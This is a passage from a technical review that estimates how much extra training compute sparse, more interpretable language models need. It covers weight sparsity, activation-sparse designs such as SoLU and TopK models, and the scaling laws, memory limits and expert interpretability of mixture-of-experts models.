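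But 93.75% sparsity is a density of 1 in 16, more than 60 times denser than the sparsest interpretable models. The closest evidence is from Frantar and colleagues, who sometimes saw slightly worse results at a density of 1 in 64, although their formula predicts a steady improvement. They suspect that imperfect pruning and optimisation caused this. If the problem gets worse at higher sparsity, the extrapolated multiplier of 280 is too low.

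Some parts of the network may not need to be sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a design by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output layer. This design loses less capability than fully sparse training, but its output layer is harder to interpret.

### Could a different chip remove the cost?

Gao and colleagues argue that the hardware disadvantage would persist even on a chip designed for sparsity. Moving weights in tiles wastes bandwidth on zeros, so the chip would have to send each weight separately to the right arithmetic unit. The wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units. They conclude that unstructured sparse models cannot catch up with dense ones in kernel efficiency.

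This argument is about how many multiplications a chip can do for its size. A chip that is poor by this measure could still run a sparse network quickly, because the network needs so few multiplications. The compute multiplier depends on how the sparse network compares with a small dense network that has the same loss. Suppose sparse multiplications run at a sixteenth of the dense speed, training is sparse throughout, including the weight gradient, and each nonzero weight is worth 3.6 dense ones. The sparse network would then take about 4.6 times as long to train as the dense one. To break even, the chip would need to run sparse multiplications at about 28% of the dense speed. Gao and colleagues could therefore be right about chip design even if the multiplier eventually fell from hundreds to single digits.

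The best evidence that weight sparsity can save time on GPUs comes from inference. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a kernel for unstructured sparsity of 50 to 70% and claims that the kernel is the first to beat dense multiplication on modern GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. The tests used an H100 generating text in batches of 16 or 32. With batches this small, a GPU spends much of its time fetching weights, so fetching fewer of them helps. Training processes far more tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters more.

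Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with about 900,000 cores that each have their own memory. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the cores of an earlier generation compute only on nonzero data, which suits unstructured sparsity. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) reports a tangible increase in training speed on the company's own systems. But the figures needed to test Gao and colleagues' claim are missing. The advertised peak of 125 quadrillion operations per second is for sparse computation, and Cerebras has not disclosed a dense equivalent, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

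Independent measurements by Shah, Di and Becchi (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3*, are less encouraging for extreme sparsity. Their kernel was up to 100 times faster than a CPU at 90% sparsity. Above 99%, its advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared, because moving data between the chip and its host computer took too long relative to the little computation left. They designed the kernel for matrices too large to fit on the chip in dense form, and streamed the nonzero entries in from the host. The weights of a small interpretable transformer would fit on the chip, so this bottleneck might not apply to it.

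## What does activation sparsity cost?

Activation sparsity takes much less compute to train than weight sparsity. The few published comparisons suggest that a model with only a handful of active neurons per token needs roughly one to six times the compute of a dense model with the same loss, compared with an estimated 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse transformers. The weights stay dense, so GPUs can run most of the computation at full speed. The extra compute comes mainly from width, because a layer that can use only a few neurons at a time needs many more in total.

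### SoLU and the information it hid

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons at Anthropic more interpretable by changing only the activation function. Theirs, called SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest inputs most of the total, so the neurons compete. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This is a soft form of sparsity, since weak activations become small but not exactly zero.

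On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. If both kinds train on the same tokens, a SoLU model needs about 1.4 to 2 times as much compute to match an ordinary one. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary ones within 5% of their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

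In a blind experiment, a researcher spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading the passages that activated it most, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The reason is unclear, but larger models may represent subtler concepts that take longer to recognise.

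The LayerNorm probably restored performance by undoing some of the sparsity. If SoLU shrinks a pattern spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again. One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with those words. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that the model kept some concepts in weak activations, where someone looking only at the strongest examples will miss them.

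Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their test for the same reason. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, instead examined the full range of activation strengths. SoLU without the LayerNorm, with its multiplier of 1.4 to 2, is therefore probably the better guide to the cost of discouraging superposition.

### How width makes up for sparsity

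The neurons that the gate switches off in the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues output exactly zero, so they cannot carry hidden information. The models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 channels. They trained on about 4.9 billion tokens from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The 35 models combine seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, with K, the number of neurons the gate keeps, set to 8, 16, 32 or 64, or with no limit. A simple formula fits their losses well (R² = 0.944):

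L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling K lowers it by about 1%. Reducing K from 64 to 8 without raising the loss requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide (8 to the power 0.015/0.038). Given the uncertainty in the two exponents, this factor could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.

The factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models, and the increase in width over a dense model is larger. The main sparse model (M = 32, K = 8) needs eight times the width of the dense model that matches its loss (M = 4). If going from 64 active neurons to 8 accounts for a factor of 2.3, going from dense to 64 accounts for a factor of about 3.5.

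The formula is less precise than its fit suggests. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss is 1.466. Because loss depends weakly on width, that error corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in width. The formula also has no term for irreducible loss, so it cannot hold for arbitrarily wide models.

Extra width doesn't help if the added neurons never fire. Every 1,000 training steps, Korznikov and colleagues reset any neuron that was almost never active, but 22.9% of neurons, about 3,750 per layer, still ended up dead at M = 64 and K = 8. With K = 16 at the same width, 15.7% were dead. The team chose M = 32 and K = 8 for its main model because this was the sparsest setting with an acceptable share of dead neurons, 3.5%.

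A second experiment helps explain how a dense layer can work with an eighth of the neurons. The team trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons in the model's middle layer, with a normalised error of about 8%. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its response from roughly 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron mixed signals for body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. Superposition predicts this mixing, and the sparse model needs its extra width to give those signals separate neurons.

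### What the extra width buys

To score interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 random neurons from the passages that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of the new passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The main sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same width. Most of the gain therefore comes from the limit on active neurons, although width alone seems to help a little, since the narrowest dense model scored 0.565.

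The test is less vulnerable than SoLU's to information hidden in weak activations, but it still under-represents them because it samples active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. The team also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found an interpretable concept for each. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprising object, but at about a tenth of its maximum it also fires on words like "that" and "it" in sentences where nothing surprising follows.

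The model's circuits are also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Setting every MLP neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit to zero kept the probability at about 95% of that value, while setting only those 11 to zero reduced it to a fifth. Across 16 prompts, the median number of neurons needed to keep 95% of the full model's probability was 12, though one prompt needed more than the 50 allowed.

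A small circuit can be an incomplete explanation. For one prompt, three neurons could produce the word "mirror" almost as well as the full model, but removing them left about 90% of the original probability, so other neurons must be able to produce it too. Korznikov and colleagues did not extract circuits from a dense model for comparison. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found circuits of about 100 MLP neurons in ordinary dense models, but they used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

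Because its neurons are known, the model is also useful for checking other interpretability methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained two kinds of sparse network, a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, on its middle layer. The sparse autoencoder reconstructs the layer's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicts the output from the layer's input. They compared what each learned with the real neurons' output weights, scoring a perfect match in direction as 1. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465.

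### From width to compute

Making the MLP eight times wider multiplies the compute for a forward pass by only 5.7, because attention stays the same size. If one unit is 256 × 256 multiplications per token, attention takes 4 units per layer in both models, one for each of its four matrices. The MLP takes 8 units in the dense model and 64 in the sparse one, which brings the totals per layer to 12 and 68.

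Skipping the inactive neurons' columns in the MLP's second matrix would cut the sparse model's forward pass to about 36 units, or 3 times the dense model's. The saving is larger in the backward pass, which normally takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Inactive neurons receive no gradient, so training could skip almost all of the MLP's backward computation.

| How the sparse model runs | Forward pass, relative to dense | Whole training step, relative to dense |
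|---|---|---|
| Dense kernels throughout | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Skips inactive neurons in the forward pass | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Skips them in both passes | 3.0 | 1.2 |

These ratios are calculated from the models' sizes, not from measured training times. They assume perfectly efficient kernels and leave out the output layer. That layer is the same size in both models, so including it would bring the ratios closer to 1. Both models were trained on far more text than is efficient for their size, so the ratios could differ in shorter runs.

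### Sparsity in the residual stream

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, tested larger models and limited the output of each layer instead of the MLP neurons. They kept only the 64 largest values in the output of every layer except the last two. They introduced the limit gradually over the first 20% of training, and trained the models on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

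In models with 24 layers and 2,048 channels, sparsity raised the loss from 2.23 to 2.45 nats per token. A dense model of the same width with eight layers reached 2.42. Counting layers alone, the sparse model therefore needs more than three times the compute of a dense model with the same loss. The increase in loss also grew with depth, from 0.09 nats at eight layers to 0.17 at 16 and 0.22 at 24, probably because later layers depend on information from earlier ones and 64 values per token cannot carry enough of it.

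Takahashi and colleagues' largest sparse model scored 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 64% for the dense model and about 25% for random guessing. They nonetheless describe the sparse models' accuracy on standard tests as competitive. The sparse models' channels did respond to a narrower range of tokens than the dense models' channels, but this is weaker evidence of interpretability than Korznikov and colleagues' scores, because a channel can respond to few tokens and still mix unrelated concepts.

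### Could expert routing remove the cost?

In the version of the Sparse Transformer that needs the least compute, a training step takes 44 units of compute per layer, and 32 of them are used to calculate the inputs of all 8,192 neurons so that the gate can select eight. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the approach used in mixture-of-experts models (MoEs) could help avoid this. MoEs routinely make their MLP layers 8 to 64 times as wide without a proportional increase in compute, so very sparse models might not have to sacrifice performance.

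A router could reduce the computation in the sparse model's forward pass to less than the dense model's. Suppose the 8,192 neurons are divided into 32 experts of 256 neurons, and a router sends each token to four experts. The gate then chooses its eight neurons from 1,024 candidates, and the forward pass takes about 8 units, compared with 12 for the dense model. But routing also changes the model, because the best eight neurons for a token may be in experts that the router didn't choose. In that case, the loss will rise. None of the team's 35 models uses a router, so the size of this effect is unknown.

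Routing alone would not make the neurons interpretable either. Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe the active units in MoEs as polysemantic. An interpretable design would have to combine routing between experts with sparse activations inside them, as MoE-X does. Alternatively, each expert could be a single neuron. PEER, a 2024 design, has more than a million of these and finds the relevant ones with a fast lookup. This would remove most of the computation needed to choose neurons, but a search for this comparison found no interpretability measurements of PEER.

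### Activation sparsity for speed

Engineers also want most neurons inactive because this can save computation. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) from Sakana AI and Nvidia trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters to use fewer neurons. The models have a gated MLP, a common variant with three matrices instead of two. The first matrix, followed by a ReLU, produces a gate for each neuron. The second produces a value that the gate multiplies, and the third writes the result back to the residual stream. If a neuron's gate is zero, the model can skip that neuron's share of the computation in the other two matrices.

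To make more gates zero, the team added an L1 penalty to the training loss, equal to the average absolute activation multiplied by a small coefficient. Unlike the gate of Korznikov and colleagues, the penalty sets no fixed limit on the number of neurons used, so a model can use more on difficult tokens. The table gives the results for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer. SiLU is the smooth activation function that many recent models use.

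| Activation function and L1 coefficient | Active neurons per token | Loss | Mean accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| ReLU, 2 × 10⁻⁵, with dead neurons revived | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| ReLU, 3 × 10⁻⁴, introduced gradually | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

Even without a penalty, the ReLU model uses only 16% of its neurons on a typical token. The recommended penalty coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵ reduces this to 0.5%. Cetin and colleagues report that at 3 × 10⁻⁵ the loss stays within 2% of the unpenalised model's, with essentially no drop in accuracy, although accuracy falls to 44.8% in one of their own comparisons. At 10⁻⁴, less than one neuron is active on average. The recommended coefficient also left more than 30% of neurons dead, but reviving them did not lower the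 loss, so they may not have hurt the model much.

Turning this sparsity into speed required new kernels. Converting activations to a compact list normally takes an extra pass through memory, which can cancel the speedup. The new kernels build the list tile by tile as the gate's matrix multiplication finishes. For training, they store most tokens' activations in a compact form with room for 128 active neurons, and send the few tokens that need more to ordinary dense kernels. The backward pass then skips the inactive neurons.

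The training speedup grows with model size. The smallest sparse model trained 1.5% more slowly than its dense counterpart, but training was 7.1% faster at 1 billion parameters, 11.6% at 1.5 billion and 21.9% at 2 billion. The 21.9% speedup is partly due to a larger batch on each GPU. In principle, perfect kernels would make a training step about 2.5 times as fast, counting only attention and MLP matrices, because only the gate's forward multiplication has to stay dense.

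Cetin and colleagues consider the increase in loss negligible, and accuracy hardly changed. But these models may still cost slightly more to train than dense ones of equal loss. Under the scaling law of Sarkar and colleagues, which has an exponent of 0.07 and an irreducible loss of 0.50, lowering the loss from 2.297 to 2.255 would take about 1.4 times as much compute. Matching the SiLU model's loss would take about 1.6 times as much. Training that is 11.6% faster makes up for only part of this. The estimate is rough because the scaling law comes from different data.

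### Nobody seems to have checked whether the fast models are readable

Cetin and colleagues did not measure whether their neurons are interpretable, and no such measurement by anyone else turned up. They did study how many neurons different tokens activate, and found that fragments of web addresses activate few while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate many. These counts indicate which tokens the model uses more computation on, but not what any neuron represents.

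The omission matters because the largest of these models, with 2 billion parameters, has only 24 active neurons per layer on an average token. It is nearly as sparse as the TinyStories models but far more capable. If its neurons were as interpretable, developers could get much of the benefit at little or no extra cost. The same automated scoring would be a reasonable first test, provided it also covered weak activations. Shrinking activations lowers an L1 penalty even if they don't reach zero, and larger output weights can compensate for the shrinkage. Weak activations could therefore carry hidden information, much as they did in SoLU.

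## Do mixture-of-experts models cost or save training compute?

Mixture-of-experts models save training compute, at least when it is measured in floating-point operations. According to recent scaling laws, models that use about 3% of their experts on each token need about 0.14 to 0.5 times as many operations as a dense model to reach the same loss. This compute multiplier doesn't account for the additional memory, traffic between GPUs and more careful training that mixture-of-experts models need.

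### How an MoE layer works

The router is a matrix with one row per expert. For each token, multiplying the residual stream by this matrix gives one number per expert. In Sarkar and colleagues' models, a sigmoid function turns each number into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token, and scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for a given token. The layer picks the first two experts and divides each of their scores by the sum of the two, which gives weights of 0.57 and 0.43. Each chosen expert, a small MLP, processes the token. The layer's output is 0.57 times the first expert's output plus 0.43 times the second's, and the layer doesn't run the other two experts.

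Real layers have many more experts. Mistral Small 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, has 128 experts, four of which process each token. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts did significantly better than those without. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect and recommends a single shared expert for large training runs.

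Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives few tokens learns little, so its scores stay low and it receives even fewer. Developers therefore have to balance the load. The older method adds a penalty to the training loss when the experts' shares of tokens are uneven. A newer method, which Sarkar and colleagues build on, adds a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, it raises the bias for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones.

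If the second expert in the example is overused and has a bias of −0.15, its selection score drops to 0.45, and the third expert, at 0.5, takes its place. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, so the weights still come from the original scores and are now 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 and 0.5/1.3 = 0.38. Sarkar and colleagues also add random noise during training, which gives experts just below the cutoff an occasional token to learn from.

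### Why MoEs avoid the penalty for scattered zeros

In an MoE, the inactive weights form whole matrices, whereas the zeros in a weight-sparse network are scattered through every matrix. Each expert's matrices are dense, so the software collects all the tokens routed to that expert and multiplies them by its matrices with a dense kernel.

The saving also covers the whole training step. If a token isn't routed to an expert, it contributes nothing to that expert's gradient, so the backward pass can skip the expert for that token too. In weight-sparse training, though, the weight gradient stays dense.

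### An early limit that depended on the data

MoEs date from 1991, and by 2017 Shazeer and others had built an MoE language model with 137 billion parameters. In 2022, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer published the Switch Transformer, which simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. The same year, Clark and others fitted the first scaling law for MoEs and concluded that these models beat dense ones only up to a certain size.

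That limit probably came from the experiment's design. Clark's group trained every model on the same amount of text, but MoEs need more text than dense models to make the best use of a given amount of compute. Tian and colleagues argue that this left the larger MoEs undertrained. Tian's training curves support this argument, because a dense model learned faster at first and the MoE caught up later.

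Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a law that reproduces part of the old result. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, the law predicts that a 32-expert model's loss is 0.135 nats below a dense model's when both have 1 billion active parameters, but only 0.072 nats below when both have 100 billion. Training the larger pair on 10 trillion tokens shrinks the gap further, to about 0.05 nats, because both models get closer to the lowest possible loss. But near that minimum, a gap of a given size takes more compute to close. When each model trains on the best amount of text for its budget, the law predicts that MoEs save a larger share of the compute as budgets grow.

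### Calculating a multiplier

The law of Ludziejewski and colleagues comes from more than 280 training runs on filtered educational web text, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. It covers dense models and MoEs with the same formula:

L = 35.91 · Ê^(−0.2285) · N^(−0.1889 + 0.0098 ln Ê) + 35.98 · Ê^0.5529 · D^(−0.1775 − 0.0259 ln Ê) + 1.3637

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ê is an adjusted number of experts, equal to 2.07 for a dense model, 8.8 for 8 experts and 29.7 for 32. It levels off at about 290, because adding experts eventually stops helping. Each expert is as wide as the dense layer it replaces, and each token uses one. For a dense model, the formula reduces to

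L = 30.36 · N^(−0.1817) + 53.98 · D^(−0.1965) + 1.3637

and for 32 experts to

L = 16.54 · N^(−0.1557) + 234.7 · D^(−0.2652) + 1.3637

With 10²² FLOPs, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens. Its loss is 0.413 + 0.381 + 1.364, or about 2.158. The 32-expert model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has 5.7 billion active parameters and trains on 88 billion tokens. Its loss is 0.500 + 0.294 + 1.364. By the 6 × N × D rule, training it takes 6 × 5.7 billion × 88 billion, or 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which gives a compute multiplier of 0.30.

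| Model with a loss of 2.158 | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 18.8 billion | 18.8 billion | 89 billion | 1 |
| 8 experts | 9.7 billion | 55 billion | 88 billion | 0.51 |
| 32 experts | 5.7 billion | 122 billion | 88 billion | 0.30 |

All three models are trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the saving comes from using fewer parameters per token. The 32-expert model makes up for having fewer active parameters by learning more from that text, as its lower second term shows.

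The result is only moderately precise. An error of 0.01 nats in the predicted loss would change the multiplier by about 14%. The result is also an extrapolation, since 10²² FLOPs is about 20 times the budget of the largest runs used to fit the law. For a dense budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is within the tested range, the multipliers are 0.60 for 8 experts and 0.36 for 32.

### A larger saving from smaller experts

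Tian and colleagues at Ant Group measured "efficiency leverage", the inverse of the compute multiplier. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for dense models and MoEs.

Their law gives a leverage of about 7.2 at 10²² FLOPs for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts on each token and has experts about a sixth as wide as the residual stream. That is a multiplier of 0.14, less than half the 0.30 calculated above for Ludziejewski and colleagues' 32-expert models, even though those models also use 3.1% (1 in 32) of their experts.

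Most of the difference seems to come from the size of the experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues use experts three times as wide as the residual stream. For experts that wide, Tian and colleagues' law gives a multiplier of 0.32, although this extrapolates well beyond the expert sizes they tested. The two laws agree less well at 10²⁰ FLOPs, where they give 0.51 and 0.36.

Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from, but shrinking them helps only up to a point. Tian and colleagues found that loss rose again when experts became too narrow, and that poor load balancing made this happen sooner. In Sarkar and colleagues' runs, the benefit levelled off once experts were about a quarter as wide as the dense layer.

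Tian and colleagues then tested their prediction by training an MoE called Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same 1 trillion tokens, and their final losses were within 0.01 nats of each other. The dense model took about seven times as many FLOPs to train. This is the most direct evidence for a large saving, though it comes from a single pair of models, trained by the team that proposed the law.

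It is less clear whether the saving keeps growing with scale. Both laws predict that it does, but in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, which tested budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs, sparsity lowered the loss by about as much at small budgets as at large ones. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. Under those conditions, the multiplier would stay roughly the same at every scale.

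### Why a twentieth of the arithmetic is not a twentyfold saving

Mistral Small 4 uses 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic per token of a dense model of the same size. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) uses 41 billion of 675 billion, so it needs about a sixteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model its size.

These ratios compare models of equal size. A dense model with 119 billion parameters, trained on the same text as Mistral Small 4, would predict that text better because it uses every parameter on every token. The compute multiplier instead compares the MoE with a smaller dense model that performs equally well.

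A mixture-of-experts model's saving in training compute can be much smaller than its ratio of total to active parameters. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion total parameters, about 20 times its active count, but it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion, so the saving was about sevenfold. DeepSeekMoE, an older model, has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, a ratio of nearly six. According to Tian and colleagues, it performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, which makes the saving about 2.5-fold.

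The saving also falls further behind the ratio of total to active parameters as models get sparser. Under the scaling law of Tian and colleagues, leverage at 10²² FLOPs cannot exceed about 14, however many experts a model has. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that loss is near its minimum and hardly changes between 18 and 25 total parameters per active parameter. Mistral Small 4 falls within that range.

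### Memory

An idle expert requires no computation but still has to be stored in memory. The 32-expert model in the table has 6.5 times as many weights as the dense model with the same loss. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 245 gigabytes instead of 38. A single H100 has 80 gigabytes. Training needs several times more memory than storing the weights alone, because the AdamW optimiser also stores two running averages for every weight.

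Memory limits can make a dense model the better choice. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated which number of experts gives the lowest loss when the finished model and its working memory for 16,000 tokens of text must fit on particular hardware.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB (one consumer GPU) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
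| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

When memory limits the model's size and the compute budget is large, the spare compute is best spent on a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Similarly, *Parameters vs FLOPs* found that below about 500 million total parameters, dense models had the lowest loss at most of the budgets tested.

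An MoE can outperform a dense model without using more memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model and MoEs with two and four experts, all with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training compute. The MoEs reached a lower loss because they used fewer parameters per token and so could train on more text.

### Traffic between GPUs and small multiplications

Large MoEs spread their experts over many GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. In Ling-mini-beta, a token's residual stream has 2,048 channels, or 4,096 bytes in half precision. Sending it to 12 experts and collecting the results takes up to 98 kilobytes per layer, or about 2 megabytes over 20 layers. An H100 at peak speed could do the arithmetic for that token's forward pass in under two microseconds, so sending the data as fast as the GPU computes would require more than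 a trillion bytes per second from each GPU. This is an upper limit, since some experts are on the same GPU as the token and GPUs usually run well below peak speed, but it shows why communication can take longer than computation.

The multiplications also become less efficient. If a GPU processes 8,192 tokens and each one goes to four of 128 experts, each expert receives 256 tokens on average, whereas a dense layer would process all 8,192 together. Sarkar and colleagues report that treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overestimate GPU efficiency by up to a factor of ten. In small models, the CPU may also be unable to start the many small operations fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

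Uneven routing makes both problems worse, since GPUs with idle experts have to wait for the busiest GPU. Some systems limit the number of tokens an expert can accept, and tokens over the limit skip that expert. This keeps training fast, but those tokens miss part of the model's processing.

Narrow experts can slow training more than high sparsity does. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that the time per FLOP rises by a factor of 2.66 from their widest experts to their narrowest, and by a factor of 1.70 from their least sparse model to their sparsest.

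Both factors compare one MoE with another. The multipliers of 0.14 and 0.30 are based only on theoretical FLOPs, so they do not show how much time an MoE saves over a dense model. An MoE with a multiplier of 0.30 still saves GPU time unless each FLOP takes more than 3.3 times as long as in the dense model, and the threshold for a multiplier of 0.14 is about seven times. With a well-built system, the saving in time is therefore probably smaller than the saving in FLOPs but still substantial.

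### Unstable training

When the load is uneven across experts, an MoE's loss can jump suddenly, and some experts may contribute little. Sarkar and colleagues had to modify the standard balancing method several times before training was stable at all the sizes they needed. Ludziejewski and colleagues kept the router in high numerical precision and started training from smaller random weights.

Settings that work for a dense model may also be wrong for an MoE. In experiments by Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best learning rate fell as the number of experts rose. Their formula gives a 32-expert model about 42% of the learning rate of a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Tian and colleagues found that MoEs also train better with larger batches, since each expert is trained on only some of the tokens. Searching for good settings takes compute that the multiplier doesn't include,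 although developers can do most of the search on small models.

### Do MoEs save less on reasoning tasks?

Two models with the same loss can differ in what they do well. An MoE stores a lot of information but does little computation per token, so it might be better at recalling facts than at tasks that need several steps of processing.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* compared models with the same pretraining loss and found that sparsity made no difference to results on tests of language understanding or world knowledge, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. It also describes a 2024 study by Jelassi and others, in which adding experts kept improving memorisation while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models. Because that study compared models with equal total parameters, the dense models used far more computation per token. Its results are evidence against using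 total parameters as a measure of reasoning ability, but weaker evidence about reasoning per FLOP.

Tian and colleagues report mixed results. Their MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, while the dense model scored 48.0. But the MoE did better on MATH, a set of competition problems (29.8 against 23.7), and on the logic test Multi-LogiEval (61.3 against 55.6). Its average over all the tests was also slightly higher (45.5 against 44.0). If there is a reasoning penalty at equal loss, it does not affect every reasoning task.

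Letting a model write out its reasoning may reduce any such penalty, because each extra token adds computation. *Parameters vs FLOPs* tested only one MoE, from the Qwen1.5 family, on school mathematics problems with answers of different lengths. The model's accuracy rose faster with longer answers than its number of active parameters would predict.

### Is sparsity itself the problem?

MoEs show that sparsity does not by itself reduce performance per unit of compute. At a fixed number of FLOPs, the sparser model usually has the lower loss, as long as nothing limits its total size. Sparsity does reduce performance per stored parameter, because a parameter that is idle on most tokens contributes less than one that is always used. This increases training compute only if the hardware has to do arithmetic for the idle parameters. Dense kernels do that arithmetic in a weight-sparse transformer,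 while an MoE skips it.

The savings measured so far are for coarse sparsity. An MoE switches off blocks of thousands or millions of weights at a time, which GPUs handle efficiently. Narrower experts come closer to the single neurons and connections that interpretability researchers want to isolate, but they take longer per FLOP, and below a certain width, narrowing them further no longer lowers the loss.

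## Are experts interpretable, and what does it cost to make them so?

Ordinary MoE training seems to produce neurons that are easier to interpret than a dense model's without using extra compute, although many of them probably remain polysemantic. Two designs, MoE-X and Monet, further encourage specialisation, and rough calculations give them compute multipliers between about 0.8 and 2. It is harder to say how much they improve interpretability, because each research group measures something different.

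### Looking for a concept in a single neuron

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 existing language models with k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between the two halves, and trained a simple linear classifier on the top k. If the classifier works with k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the concept, whereas needing dozens means the concept is spread out.

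The test covered 58 concepts from four groups (parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text), with k between 1 and 64. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used each model's best layer and, in an MoE, the best expert. They compared MoEs with dense models that had similar numbers of active parameters, from the same family where possible.

The experts did better on almost every concept. The gap was widest at k = 1, where the experts often came close to a perfect F1 score. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the tokens that have the concept and rarely flags others. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

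MoEs store more parameters than dense models with the same active count, which could explain the result. But OLMoE-1B-7B, with 1 billion active parameters, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total and uses seven times as many per token. These are finished models with different training histories, so the comparisons can't be used to calculate a compute multiplier.

### Why the probes may flatter experts

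Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each expert's probe only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done part of the classification. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert have the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.95 (2 × 0.9 / 1.9), compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after this filtering, an expert could score well without having a neuron for the concept.

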